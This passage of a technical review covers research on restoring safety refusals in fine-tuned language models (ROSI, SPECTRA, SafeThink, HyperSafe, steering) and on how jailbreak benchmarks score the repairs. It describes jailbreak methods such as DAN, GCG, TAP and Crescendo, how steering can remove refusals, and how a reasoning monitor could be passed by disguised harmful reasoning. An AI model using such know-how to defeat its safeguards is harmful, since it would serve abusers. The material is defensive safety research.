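The most direct test of whether ROSI can reactivate refusals used the Dolphin models, which their developers deliberately fine-tuned to ignore safety. These models refuse so rarely that Abu Shairah and colleagues did not expect to find a usable direction in them, so they extracted the direction while a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, then removed the prompt before testing. They also tried extracting it without the prompt. The table gives the share of harmful instructions refused.

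| Model | Before ROSI | ROSI, direction found with safety prompt | ROSI, direction found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Dolphin Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Dolphin Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Dolphin Mistral-24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that even uncensored models retain a latent safety direction. The last column supports this for only one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B. It refused far more after an edit that used no instruction to refuse, which is good evidence of dormant refusals. The other three refused fewer of the test instructions after the edit, although the Qwen model became more resistant to jailbreaks. On HarmBench, for example, its attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 32.2%.

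The system prompt lists the kinds of request to refuse and specifies how each refusal must begin. ROSI may therefore have written the effect of an instruction into the weights, and this might be possible in any model that follows instructions. Activations from the Qwen model fit this explanation. Adding the prompt separated its activations on harmful and harmless requests, which had overlapped heavily. The control proposed earlier, a similar model that never had safety training, would help settle this.

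The restored refusals were also easy to get around. After the repair, the Llama-3.1-8B version refused every plain request in the test, but DAN prompts, which tell a model to act as a character without rules, still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

ROSI restored few of the refusals lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with a LoRA adapter lowered its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and applying ROSI afterwards raised it only to 85.5%. Applying ROSI before the same fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%. A developer who controls the fine-tuning would therefore probably benefit more from applying ROSI before it than after.

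### How SPECTRA targets harmful requests

SPECTRA (spectral refusal alignment) is a method for restoring refusals in models that have lost them. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the refusal direction r from the safety-trained model as it was before fine-tuning. They then edit the output matrix of the attention block, the feed-forward block, or both, in one layer of the fine-tuned model.

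To make the edit respond mainly to harmful requests, they run the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and collect the inputs X to each matrix W. Singular value decomposition of the outputs WX ranks the directions that are most active on those prompts. SPECTRA keeps the top ρ directions as the columns of a matrix U and forms Π = UUᵀ, which projects any vector onto the subspace they span. It then sets W̃ = ΠW, the part of the matrix that writes to this subspace, and makes the update

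W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃.

A short derivation explains what the update does. Let h = Wx be the matrix's original output for an input x. The new output is

h′ = W′x = Wx + α r rᵀΠWx = h + α r (rᵀΠh).

Since rᵀΠh is a single number, we can write this as

h′ = h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh.

Editing the weights therefore has the same effect as adding the refusal direction to the output by an amount, β, that varies with the input. Chhabra and colleagues expect β to be large on harmful requests, whose outputs should lie mostly in the chosen subspace, and close to zero on harmless ones. The theorem gives the formula for β but does not guarantee that β will differ in this way.

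Here is an invented example with r = (1, 0), α = 0.5 and Π equal to the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing.

| Original output h | rᵀΠh | β | New output h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | (0, 3) |
| (−2, 3) | −2 | −1 | (−3, 3) |

The edit multiplies the refusal component by 1.5, whether that component is positive or negative. It therefore strengthens a refusal signal that has survived fine-tuning, but it cannot create one if none remains, and it pushes a negative component further from refusal. When Π removes part of the space, β depends on the component of h along Πr instead of r, so the edit still works only if there is some existing signal to amplify.

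The sign matters because a value of zero along r does not naturally correspond to "no refusal". In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) note that typical activations often lie far from zero. Suppose outputs average −4 along r on harmful requests and −10 on harmless ones. The edit in the example would move these averages to −6 and −15. The gap between them would grow, but both would move away from refusal. Marshall and colleagues' steering method measures from the harmless average instead of from zero. If SPECTRA did the same, harmless outputs would stay at −10 on average and harmful ones would move up to −1.

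In practice, the edits are smaller than in the example. The reported values of α range from 0.01 to 0.1, although the effective strength also depends on the length of r, which enters the formula twice. The subspace is broad, because ρ is at least half of the full rank in every model. For the two Gemma models, the strength for the feed-forward matrix is 0.00, so the repair seems to come from the attention matrix alone.

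### Choosing the model and layer for the direction

Fine-tuning can change the layer and token position where the selection rule finds the best direction. The rule chose layer 14 and the last prompt token in the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, but layer 13 and the fifth token from the end in a version fine-tuned on medical data. Chhabra and colleagues therefore tested each model's direction at both layers and also tried the difference between the two directions. For this comparison, they left out the projection and edited the full matrices.

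The table gives attack success rates on the medical model. The GCG attack searches for a string of characters to append to a request so that the model complies. In the decoding attacks, the attacker varies how the model samples its words, with or without the usual chat template.

| Direction | Layer edited | GCG | Decoding attack, with template | Decoding attack, no template | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
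| None | – | 31% | 1.4% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Original model's | 13 | 4% | 2.8% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Original model's | 14 | 20% | 3.2% | 11.6% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 13 | 25% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 14 | 27% | 1.8% | 18.6% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned minus original | 13 | 4% | 8.0% | 13.6% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned minus original | 14 | 18% | 4.6% | 14.4% | 1% |

The best combination used the original model's direction at the layer chosen from the fine-tuned model. It cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, but the success rate of the decoding attack with the template rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. Chhabra and colleagues used this combination in all their later experiments. They chose it based on one model, so the best layer for other models may differ.

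### Why the older direction works better

At layer 13 of the medical model, fine-tuning made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along both directions, and the layer wrote about a quarter less along each. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that fine-tuning damages the newer direction more. Almost all of the loss came from the layer's inputs rather than changes to its own weights, so the damage must lie in earlier layers. SPECTRA compensates for the weaker incoming signal but does not repair the source of the damage.

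The two directions differed much more in how selectively the edit responded to harmful requests. Chhabra and colleagues compared the average size of rᵀΠWx on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. With the older direction, the average was much larger on harmful requests than on harmless ones, while the difference was small with the newer direction. At that token, the edit with the older direction therefore pushes the model towards refusal mostly when the request is harmful.

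However, the direction from the older model was taken at the last token and the direction from the fine-tuned model four tokens earlier, so the older direction's advantage may come from the token position rather than the model. Injecting a direction taken from the fine-tuned model at the last token would show which explanation is right, but the comparison does not include that test.

Other research gives some independent support for using the original model. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction drifts during fine-tuning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses a direction computed in advance, because one recomputed during training was too unstable to control refusals reliably. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that pruning also shifts the direction and makes models less safe, while quantisation,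 which stores weights at lower precision, preserves both the direction and safety.

### SPECTRA's results on five models

Chhabra and colleagues applied the full method to five published models. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair. GPTFuzz generates variations on known jailbreak prompts, and TAP uses another language model to rewrite a request repeatedly. The last column gives the rates for harmful requests in the model's own field.

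| Model | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31.0% → 6.0% | 8.8% → 0.0% | 22.0% → 0.0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 66.0% → 43.0% | 15.0% → 13.0% | 58.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62.0% → 47.0% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28.0% → 0.0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36.0% → 0.0% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36.0% → 0.0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66.0% → 1.0% | 64.7% → 0.0% | 8.0% → 10.0% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

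The repair worked best on the Gemma models. The GCG results are fairly strong evidence because Chhabra and colleagues reran the search on each repaired model instead of reusing old attack strings. The Llama law and finance models remained vulnerable to GCG, and the finance model's improvement in its own field was about two responses out of 142.

We cannot tell from these figures how much safety the method restored, because they don't include results from before fine-tuning. Four of the five models already refused at least 99 of 100 plain AdvBench requests before the repair. SPECTRA lowered the attack success rate on those requests for the fifth, the Gemma finance model, from 21% to 0%. For the other four, most of the evidence concerns how they handle attacks and requests in their own fields.

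The models kept most of their skills. Both medical models scored the same on two medical benchmarks before and after the repair, while legal and financial scores rose or fell by about one to three points. The Gemma finance model lost five points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and 3.5 points on a test of logical inference.

SPECTRA also caused few false refusals. On 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, the refusal rate rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points for ROSI and 15.0 for SafeMERGE. The comparison doesn't include how safe each rival method made the same models, and a weaker repair would cause fewer false refusals. ROSI's figure is also higher than Abu Shairah and colleagues found for most models, so the settings may have put it at a disadvantage. Alpaca instructions are mostly ordinary requests, which makes them an easier test than XSTest.

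### Whether refusal has one direction or many

Both methods assume that one direction is enough to control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for such directions using gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. It found several in the same model that control refusal independently, as well as cones in which every direction controls it. On XSTest, the optimised directions also balanced refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones better than the difference of means did. A developer who uses the standard recipe may therefore get a usable direction but not the best one.

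Different reasons for refusing also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from requests that models might decline because they were harmful, lacked information, or asked for something the model could not do. The cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, which means many pairs were far from parallel.

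Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, making them refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. With the main safety direction at the reported strength, Gemma refused every prompt in the test, harmful or not. No direction can outperform another when the model refuses everything, but Joad and colleagues report that the two refusal rates also rose together as they increased the strength. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording. Some directions led the model to say that it was not human, and others led it to cite safety or the law.

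To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of more interpretable features. They found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a subject or style. Consistent with this, removing a direction computed from a single kind of request usually eliminated few refusals across the whole test set, whereas removing one averaged over all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87%.

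In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions a developer needs to control refusals. They used several statistical methods to build sets of one, two, three and five directions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction worked nearly as well as more for refusals that come from safety training, and different methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. However, even five directions did not reliably control refusals that come from an instruction to decline every request. The study covers only two fairly small models, with 50 test examples in each setting.

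These results are compatible. A model can have many directions that affect refusal, and strengthening any one of them may still be enough to raise its refusal rate, so the existence of several directions does not by itself undermine ROSI or SPECTRA. A more serious problem for this kind of repair is that strengthening a direction equally for every request also worsens the model's responses to harmless ones. A repair therefore also needs a way to recognise harmful requests, which SPECTRA's projection is meant to provide.

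Wang and colleagues found that a single safety direction controlled refusals of harmful requests whether or not the prompt told the model to refuse them. The direction that Abu Shairah and colleagues extracted with a safety prompt in the Dolphin experiments may therefore be more like an ordinary safety direction than a general direction for obeying instructions to refuse. But Wang and colleagues tested models with intact safety training, so their results don't establish that the Dolphin models had kept their safety training.

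Strengthening safety refusals in a specialised model, such as a medical one, might also make it more likely to decline when it is merely uncertain, because the two kinds of refusal overlap internally. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that a model cannot answer, such as those about fictional people. At the layer where the internal directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Neither ROSI's nor SPECTRA's tests measure this side effect directly.

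Strengthening one direction may also be less effective in reasoning models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in a distilled DeepSeek model depends on the written reasoning as well as on the direction in the activations. There are no published results for either repair on reasoning models.

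## Restoring refusals while the model is running

ROSI and SPECTRA change the weights once, before anyone uses the model. A developer can instead intervene each time the model handles a request, by adding text to its reasoning, attaching a second network or changing its activations. This leaves the weights that hold the new skill unchanged, but the repair works only while the extra component is switched on.

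### How SafeThink corrects reasoning

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeThink, a method for models that reason in writing about images as well as text. These models also lose refusals. On Hades, a set of harmful requests paired with images, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on it.

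SafeThink checks a model's reasoning one step at a time. After each step, a monitor scores the reasoning so far from −1 (harmful) to 1 (safe). The monitor in the main experiments is Llama Guard 3, the classifier that Li and colleagues used as a judge. If the score is below 0, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and samples new candidates for the same step. In one test, an image contained a request for ways to exploit a web application. The model began working out how to do it, but declined to help after SafeThink inserted the phrase.

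To choose the phrase, the researchers showed GPT-4 samples of unsafe reasoning and asked for corrections of one to five tokens. They wanted the phrase s that changes the model's behaviour least while making a safe step likely enough:

minimise KL(π(· | x, z, s) ‖ π(· | x, z)) subject to P(score ≥ τ) ≥ ρ.

Here x is the request, z is the reasoning so far, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next step. The threshold τ is the lowest acceptable score, and ρ is the required probability of reaching it. Phrases that mentioned safety raised the scores above the threshold, but "Wait, think again", which only asked the model to reconsider, did not.

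Repeated sampling without the phrase also failed, because even the safest of up to 20 candidates for a step scored below the threshold. When the researchers added the phrase, two candidates could be enough to reach it.

SafeThink sets the threshold τ to 0 because GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses safe once the score passed 0, and higher scores hardly increased that share. Raising τ to 0.3 lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, from 65.0% to 61.4%, because SafeThink then interrupted harmless reasoning.

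### SafeThink's results

Ghosal and colleagues tested six open models on four jailbreak benchmarks. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer. The table compares SafeThink with three simpler defences.

| Defence | Average attack success | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| No reasoning (ZeroThink) | 31.1% | 54.4% |
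| Very short reasoning (LessThink) | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start (ZS-SafePath) | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

In the largest improvements, R1-Onevision's attack success rate on Hades fell from 69.1% to 5.7%, and LlamaV-o1's on JailbreakV-28K, which uses disguised text prompts, fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. SafeThink also avoided the loss of maths accuracy that Li and colleagues found with safety prompts. Their prompts applied to every request, whereas SafeThink adds its phrase only after a low score, which should be rare on a maths problem.

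The researchers then allowed SafeThink to act only in the first few reasoning steps. In three model-benchmark pairings, attack success fell steeply within three steps, often within two, and then levelled off. They argue that a model forms its plan early and then elaborates on it. This seems at odds with the refusal cliff, which comes at the end of the reasoning. However, the refusal cliff was found in different models, and harmful reasoning counts as a failure in SafeThink's tests even if the model then refuses, which favours early intervention.

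The results depend on the monitor, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. Another monitor, Qwen-Guard-3, worked about as well and cut LlamaV-o1's rate to 4.8%. But if an attacker disguises harmful reasoning well enough to get a passing score, SafeThink never inserts the phrase. The test is also not fully independent, because the 500 requests used to choose the phrase came from the same four benchmarks. MathVista cannot show how often SafeThink would interrupt harmless questions about topics such as medicines or weapons, because maths problems seldom resemble harmful requests.

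### How HyperSafe builds a safety network for each model

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) attach a small side network to the fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights. Before the model answers a prompt, the side network takes the model's activations on that prompt as input and returns a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

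Each fine-tuned model gets its own side network, based on a fingerprint of its activations. To take the fingerprint, the developer runs the model on 50 prompts from its field and averages the activations at every layer l:

a_l = (h_l(x₁) + … + h_l(x_N)) / N,

where h_l(x_i) is the activation after the last token of prompt x_i, and N is 50. A hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output is the weights of another network, then turns these averages into the side network's weights. This takes less than a minute on one GPU and requires no harmful examples.

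The side network has 12 narrow layers and 3% to 4% as many parameters as the main model. Each layer k mixes what the main model has computed with what the side network has computed so far:

input_k = μ_k · W h_model + (1 − μ_k) · h_side.

W shrinks the main model's activation to the side network's width, and μ_k, which the hypernetwork also sets, controls the mix. If μ_k is 0.8, the main model supplies 80% of the input.

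The preparation takes much more work. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned 22 copies of one starting model, each on a different data set. For each copy, they trained a side network on about 7,000 BeaverTails prompts plus harmless prompts from that copy's data set. They then trained the hypernetwork to predict those side networks from the fingerprints. In each of three tests, they held back four data sets and trained the hypernetwork on the other 18.

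The next table shows results averaged over the 12 held-back versions of each model. It includes the one-example repair that Zhang, He and colleagues developed, as Aliev and colleagues ran it. The last three columns show harmful rates.

| Model | Repair | Task accuracy | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 47.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 69.3% | 22.4% | 23.3% | 22.2% |
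| Llama-3-8B | One example | 54.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | HyperSafe | 68.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Before fine-tuning | 53.4% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 73.0% | 19.2% | 18.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | One example | 66.6% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | HyperSafe | 72.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

HyperSafe reduced average rates of harmful responses from between 19% and 31% to almost zero, and no version exceeded 0.7%. All three benchmarks consist of plain requests, so the figures don't show how it would handle jailbreaks.

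The Llama model lost more accuracy than average on some tasks. Its score fell from 94.1% to 90.6% on news classification and from 37.8% to 34.4% on Dolly. Harmless prompts that pass the side network reach an unchanged model, so most of this loss probably comes from false refusals.

The one-example repair did far more damage in Aliev and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own. The repaired Llama model's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Aliev and colleagues may have used less suitable settings, but their result is a reason not to assume that training on one refusal is harmless for every model.

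### Reactivated refusals or an outside filter

HyperSafe is closer to a filter than to a reactivated refusal mechanism. Its side network learned what to block from thousands of labelled prompts, and it blocks more than the original models did before fine-tuning. The side network reads the fine-tuned model's activations, so it may rely on the model's remaining ability to recognise harm. But new weights determine whether to refuse, and without the side network the fine-tuned model still answers harmful requests.

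The fingerprint also seems to matter little for blocking harmful prompts. When Aliev and colleagues took it from only ten prompts, the harmful rate on BeaverTails was 0.0%, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 86.9% to 82.3%. A side network made for a LoRA-trained model also worked unchanged on a fully fine-tuned version. Matching the side network to the model seems mainly to prevent false refusals.

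Llama Guard 4, a separate general-purpose filter with 12 billion parameters, did worse than HyperSafe. With it, the harmful rate was 6.5% on AdvBench, 6.7% on HEx-PHI and 53.6% on BeaverTails. AdvBench and HEx-PHI give the fairer comparison, since HyperSafe's side networks were trained on BeaverTails labels.

In SafeThink, an outside classifier detects the problem, but the model writes the refusal itself, after a phrase that does not specify what to refuse. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour remains latent in these models. Their results fit that view, but ordinary instruction-following could also explain them, as with the safety prompts discussed earlier.

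### The cost of steering towards refusal

Activation steering changes the model's internal computation directly. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a fixed vector, such as the refusal direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. ROSI and SPECTRA write a similar push into the weights, whereas steering applies it at run time, so an operator can change α or set it to zero at any moment.

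An early study found that this can have significant drawbacks. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, into 24,576 features. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, which left fewer than 100 candidates. They fixed each candidate at a high value, tested the model on 250 prompts, and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe requests.

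The table shows the effect of holding that feature at 10 or 12 on every prompt. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, which includes disguised requests. Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, leads the model towards harmful content over several messages.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attack success | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
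| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused most harmless prompts and its maths accuracy fell by more than half. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model refused no benchmark questions, so the scores fell because its answers got worse. The system prompt stopped more multi-turn attacks than either setting did and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged.

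Later methods try to steer only when the request is harmful. *AlphaSteer*, for example, replaces the fixed vector with s = Δh, where h is the model's activation and Δ is a matrix learned in advance. Training constrains Δ so that s is close to zero for harmless requests and large for harmful ones. According to *AlphaSteer* (2025), performance on ordinary tasks stays the same as the steering gets stronger, while it falls with earlier methods.

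Ordinary tasks may be too easy to reveal the side effects of steering. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaSteer and three other steering methods to four models. They collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered and wrote 29 variations of each, 19 harmful and ten harmless. The harmless ones reused either the request's structure or its alarming words. Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, could stay nearly the same while the models refused far more of these harmless variations. A developer who checks a steering repair only with a knowledge test could therefore miss most of the damage.

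Steering can be more selective at moderate strength. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a steering direction for Qwen3-8B with a false refusal rate near zero at moderate strength and about 21% at the highest strength tested. The direction came from comparing the model with a version trained to resist jailbreaks, so the developer has to train that version first.

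How well steering works also depends on how the model learned to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models on example answers, on answers with written safety reasoning, or on pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal directions differed with the training method even when the base model was the same, so steering settings that work on one model may fail on another. No method combined refusals that were spread across many components, preserved general ability and were easy to correct with small edits.

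### When steering for other purposes weakens refusals

Developers also use steering to change a model's tone, personality or format, and this can remove refusals by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even steering a model to write in JSON, a data format, made jailbreaks more successful.

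A vector's effect depends largely on its angle to the refusal direction. Attack success rises when the vector points partly against the refusal direction and falls when it points partly along it. For one type of jailbreak, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

The obvious correction is to remove the overlap. If r is the refusal direction with length 1, the corrected vector is

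v⊥ = v − (vᵀr)r.

For v = (−3, 4) and r = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4), which no longer pushes against refusal. In the five larger models, the correction typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild the part the correction removed.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, did much better by learning which direction to remove. They optimise for the direction whose removal best preserves refusals of harmful requests, while requiring that the vector keep its intended effect and not increase false refusals. The table gives the average attack success rate over three traits and seven kinds of attack.

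| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, because the optimisation also rewards extra refusals. The correction remained effective against three attacks not used in training. On average, the corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. False refusals on XSTest were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. When the researchers dropped both constraints for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 50 points.

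A safety repair applied while the model is running can therefore fail because of another run-time change. An operator who adds a vector for a friendlier tone should test refusals again with both the repair and the vector switched on.

### Why written reasoning resists steering

Yang and colleagues measured how much written reasoning contributes to refusal in R1-8B. They gave the model 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, steered it away from refusal (the opposite of restoring refusals), and counted how often it complied.

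When the researchers kept the model's original reasoning and let it rewrite only the answer, it complied with 39% of the requests under steering. When they removed the reasoning, it complied with 70%, so the original reasoning had been helping the model refuse. When they let it write new reasoning under steering, it complied with 94%. They then turned steering off and gave the model the reasoning it had written under steering. It complied with 48%, which means the text alone caused part of the effect.

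Yan and colleagues had found that turning reasoning off made Qwen3 models safer, which looks like the opposite result. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so its reasoning probably contained arguments for refusing. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the reasoning sometimes led to a harmful answer. Reasoning may reinforce whichever decision it has moved towards, whether to refuse or to comply.

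If the same holds when steering towards refusal, a repair that acts only on the final answer will have to overcome reasoning that already favours compliance, so it would be better to start earlier, as SafeThink does. Yang and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal, and their results come from one model. Their baseline is also uncertain. They report that R1-8B refused all 100 requests they drew from JailbreakBench, but Li and colleagues found that the same model gave harmful answers to 33% of that benchmark.

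### Run-time repairs compared with weight edits

Run-time repairs are easier to undo than weight edits, but they add work to every request.

| Repair | Preparation for each model | Extra work per request | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeThink | None, once the phrase is chosen | A monitor scores the reasoning steps | Switch off the monitor |
| HyperSafe | Under a minute, after training a hypernetwork for the parent model | A side network reads the prompt | Detach the side network |
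| Activation steering | Finding a vector and testing its strength | A small addition to the activations | Set the strength to zero |
| Weight edit | Seconds for the fastest methods, plus testing | None | Restore a saved copy |

SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that took about 7 to 9 seconds, and the operator also needs enough memory for the monitor. HyperSafe is efficient for someone who repairs many versions of one model, but training the hypernetwork makes little sense for a single version. A weight edit adds no computation at run time, and Chhabra and colleagues designed SPECTRA to avoid intervening while the model runs.

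The choice also depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts a model can keep a run-time repair on for every customer and adjust it within minutes if it causes false refusals. Customers cannot remove it, because they never handle the software that runs the model. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the monitor, side network or steering vector. A weight edit stays in the file, so a user has to change the weights to remove it, although further fine-tuning may remove it by accident.

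## How well jailbreak tests measure the repair

Most of the evidence for these repairs compares the percentage of harmful requests a model answered before the repair with the percentage it answered afterwards. Both percentages depend on which requests were used, how hard the researchers tried to get around the refusals, and which judge scored the responses, so a rate of 1% after a repair can mean that the repair is strong or that the test was easy to pass.

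### What the main benchmarks contain

Six sets of prompts appear often in this research. For OR-Bench, the table lists the sizes of the two parts that Seth and colleagues use.

| Benchmark | Contents | How it scores a response |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful instructions | The attack succeeds if the response contains no typical refusal phrase |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests, sorted by subject and type | A trained classifier decides whether the response carries out the request |
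| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one | A language model labels the response safe or unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | Forbidden requests with a scoring guide | The score depends on whether the model refuses and how useful its answer is |
| XSTest | 450 prompts, many of them harmless but similar to harmful ones | Refusing a harmless prompt is an error |
| OR-Bench | 655 toxic prompts and 1,320 harmless but alarming ones | Refusal is correct on the toxic prompts and an error on the others |

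Researchers often use one benchmark's prompts but score the responses with a different judge. Li and colleagues, for example, used Llama Guard 3 as the judge for both AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The rates of harmful responses that two papers report on the same benchmark may therefore measure different things. JailbreakBench includes 300 human-labelled examples for calibrating its judge, but according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), the benchmark does not report how well the human raters agreed on each prompt.

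StrongREJECT has the most detailed definition of success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give its formula as

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8.

Here r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not. The ratings s and c measure how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal always scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625, and an answer rated 2 on both scores 0.25. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, so only the first answer would count as a successful attack.

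### Plain requests, fixed jailbreaks and adaptive attacks

The easiest test gives the model each harmful request in plain words. A harder one applies a known jailbreak technique to the request. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses six techniques, including role-play and rewriting the request as a poem, on each of the 520 AdvBench requests, producing 3,120 prompts. Every model receives the same prompts, so the test doesn't measure how a model responds when an attacker changes tactics after a refusal.

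Adaptive attacks change tactics during the attack. They include GCG and TAP, both used to test SPECTRA, and PAIR, which rewrites requests much as TAP does. To test a repair properly, researchers have to rerun the search on the repaired model, because a string that worked on the damaged model may fail after even a small change to the weights. The table lists, for several repairs, the hardest kind of test in the main results.

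| Hardest test | Repairs |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | SafeReAct, HyperSafe, SafeMERGE, the one-example repair |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts | ROSI, SafeThink, the repairs in SafeTune's comparison |
| Attacks rerun on the repaired model | SPECTRA |

How well a repair appears to work can depend heavily on the kind of test. After ROSI, the uncensored Llama model refused every plain request but still complied with most DAN prompts. SPECTRA's Llama law model refused all 100 plain requests, but the GCG attack succeeded on 43%.

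For that GCG test, Chhabra and colleagues ran three independent searches of 500 steps on each model and kept the three most successful strings. The attack adapts to the repaired weights but does not use knowledge of how SPECTRA works. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently adaptive attack could probably get around the repair.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

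1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p at 1%, an attacker who tries 90 times has about a 60% chance of success.

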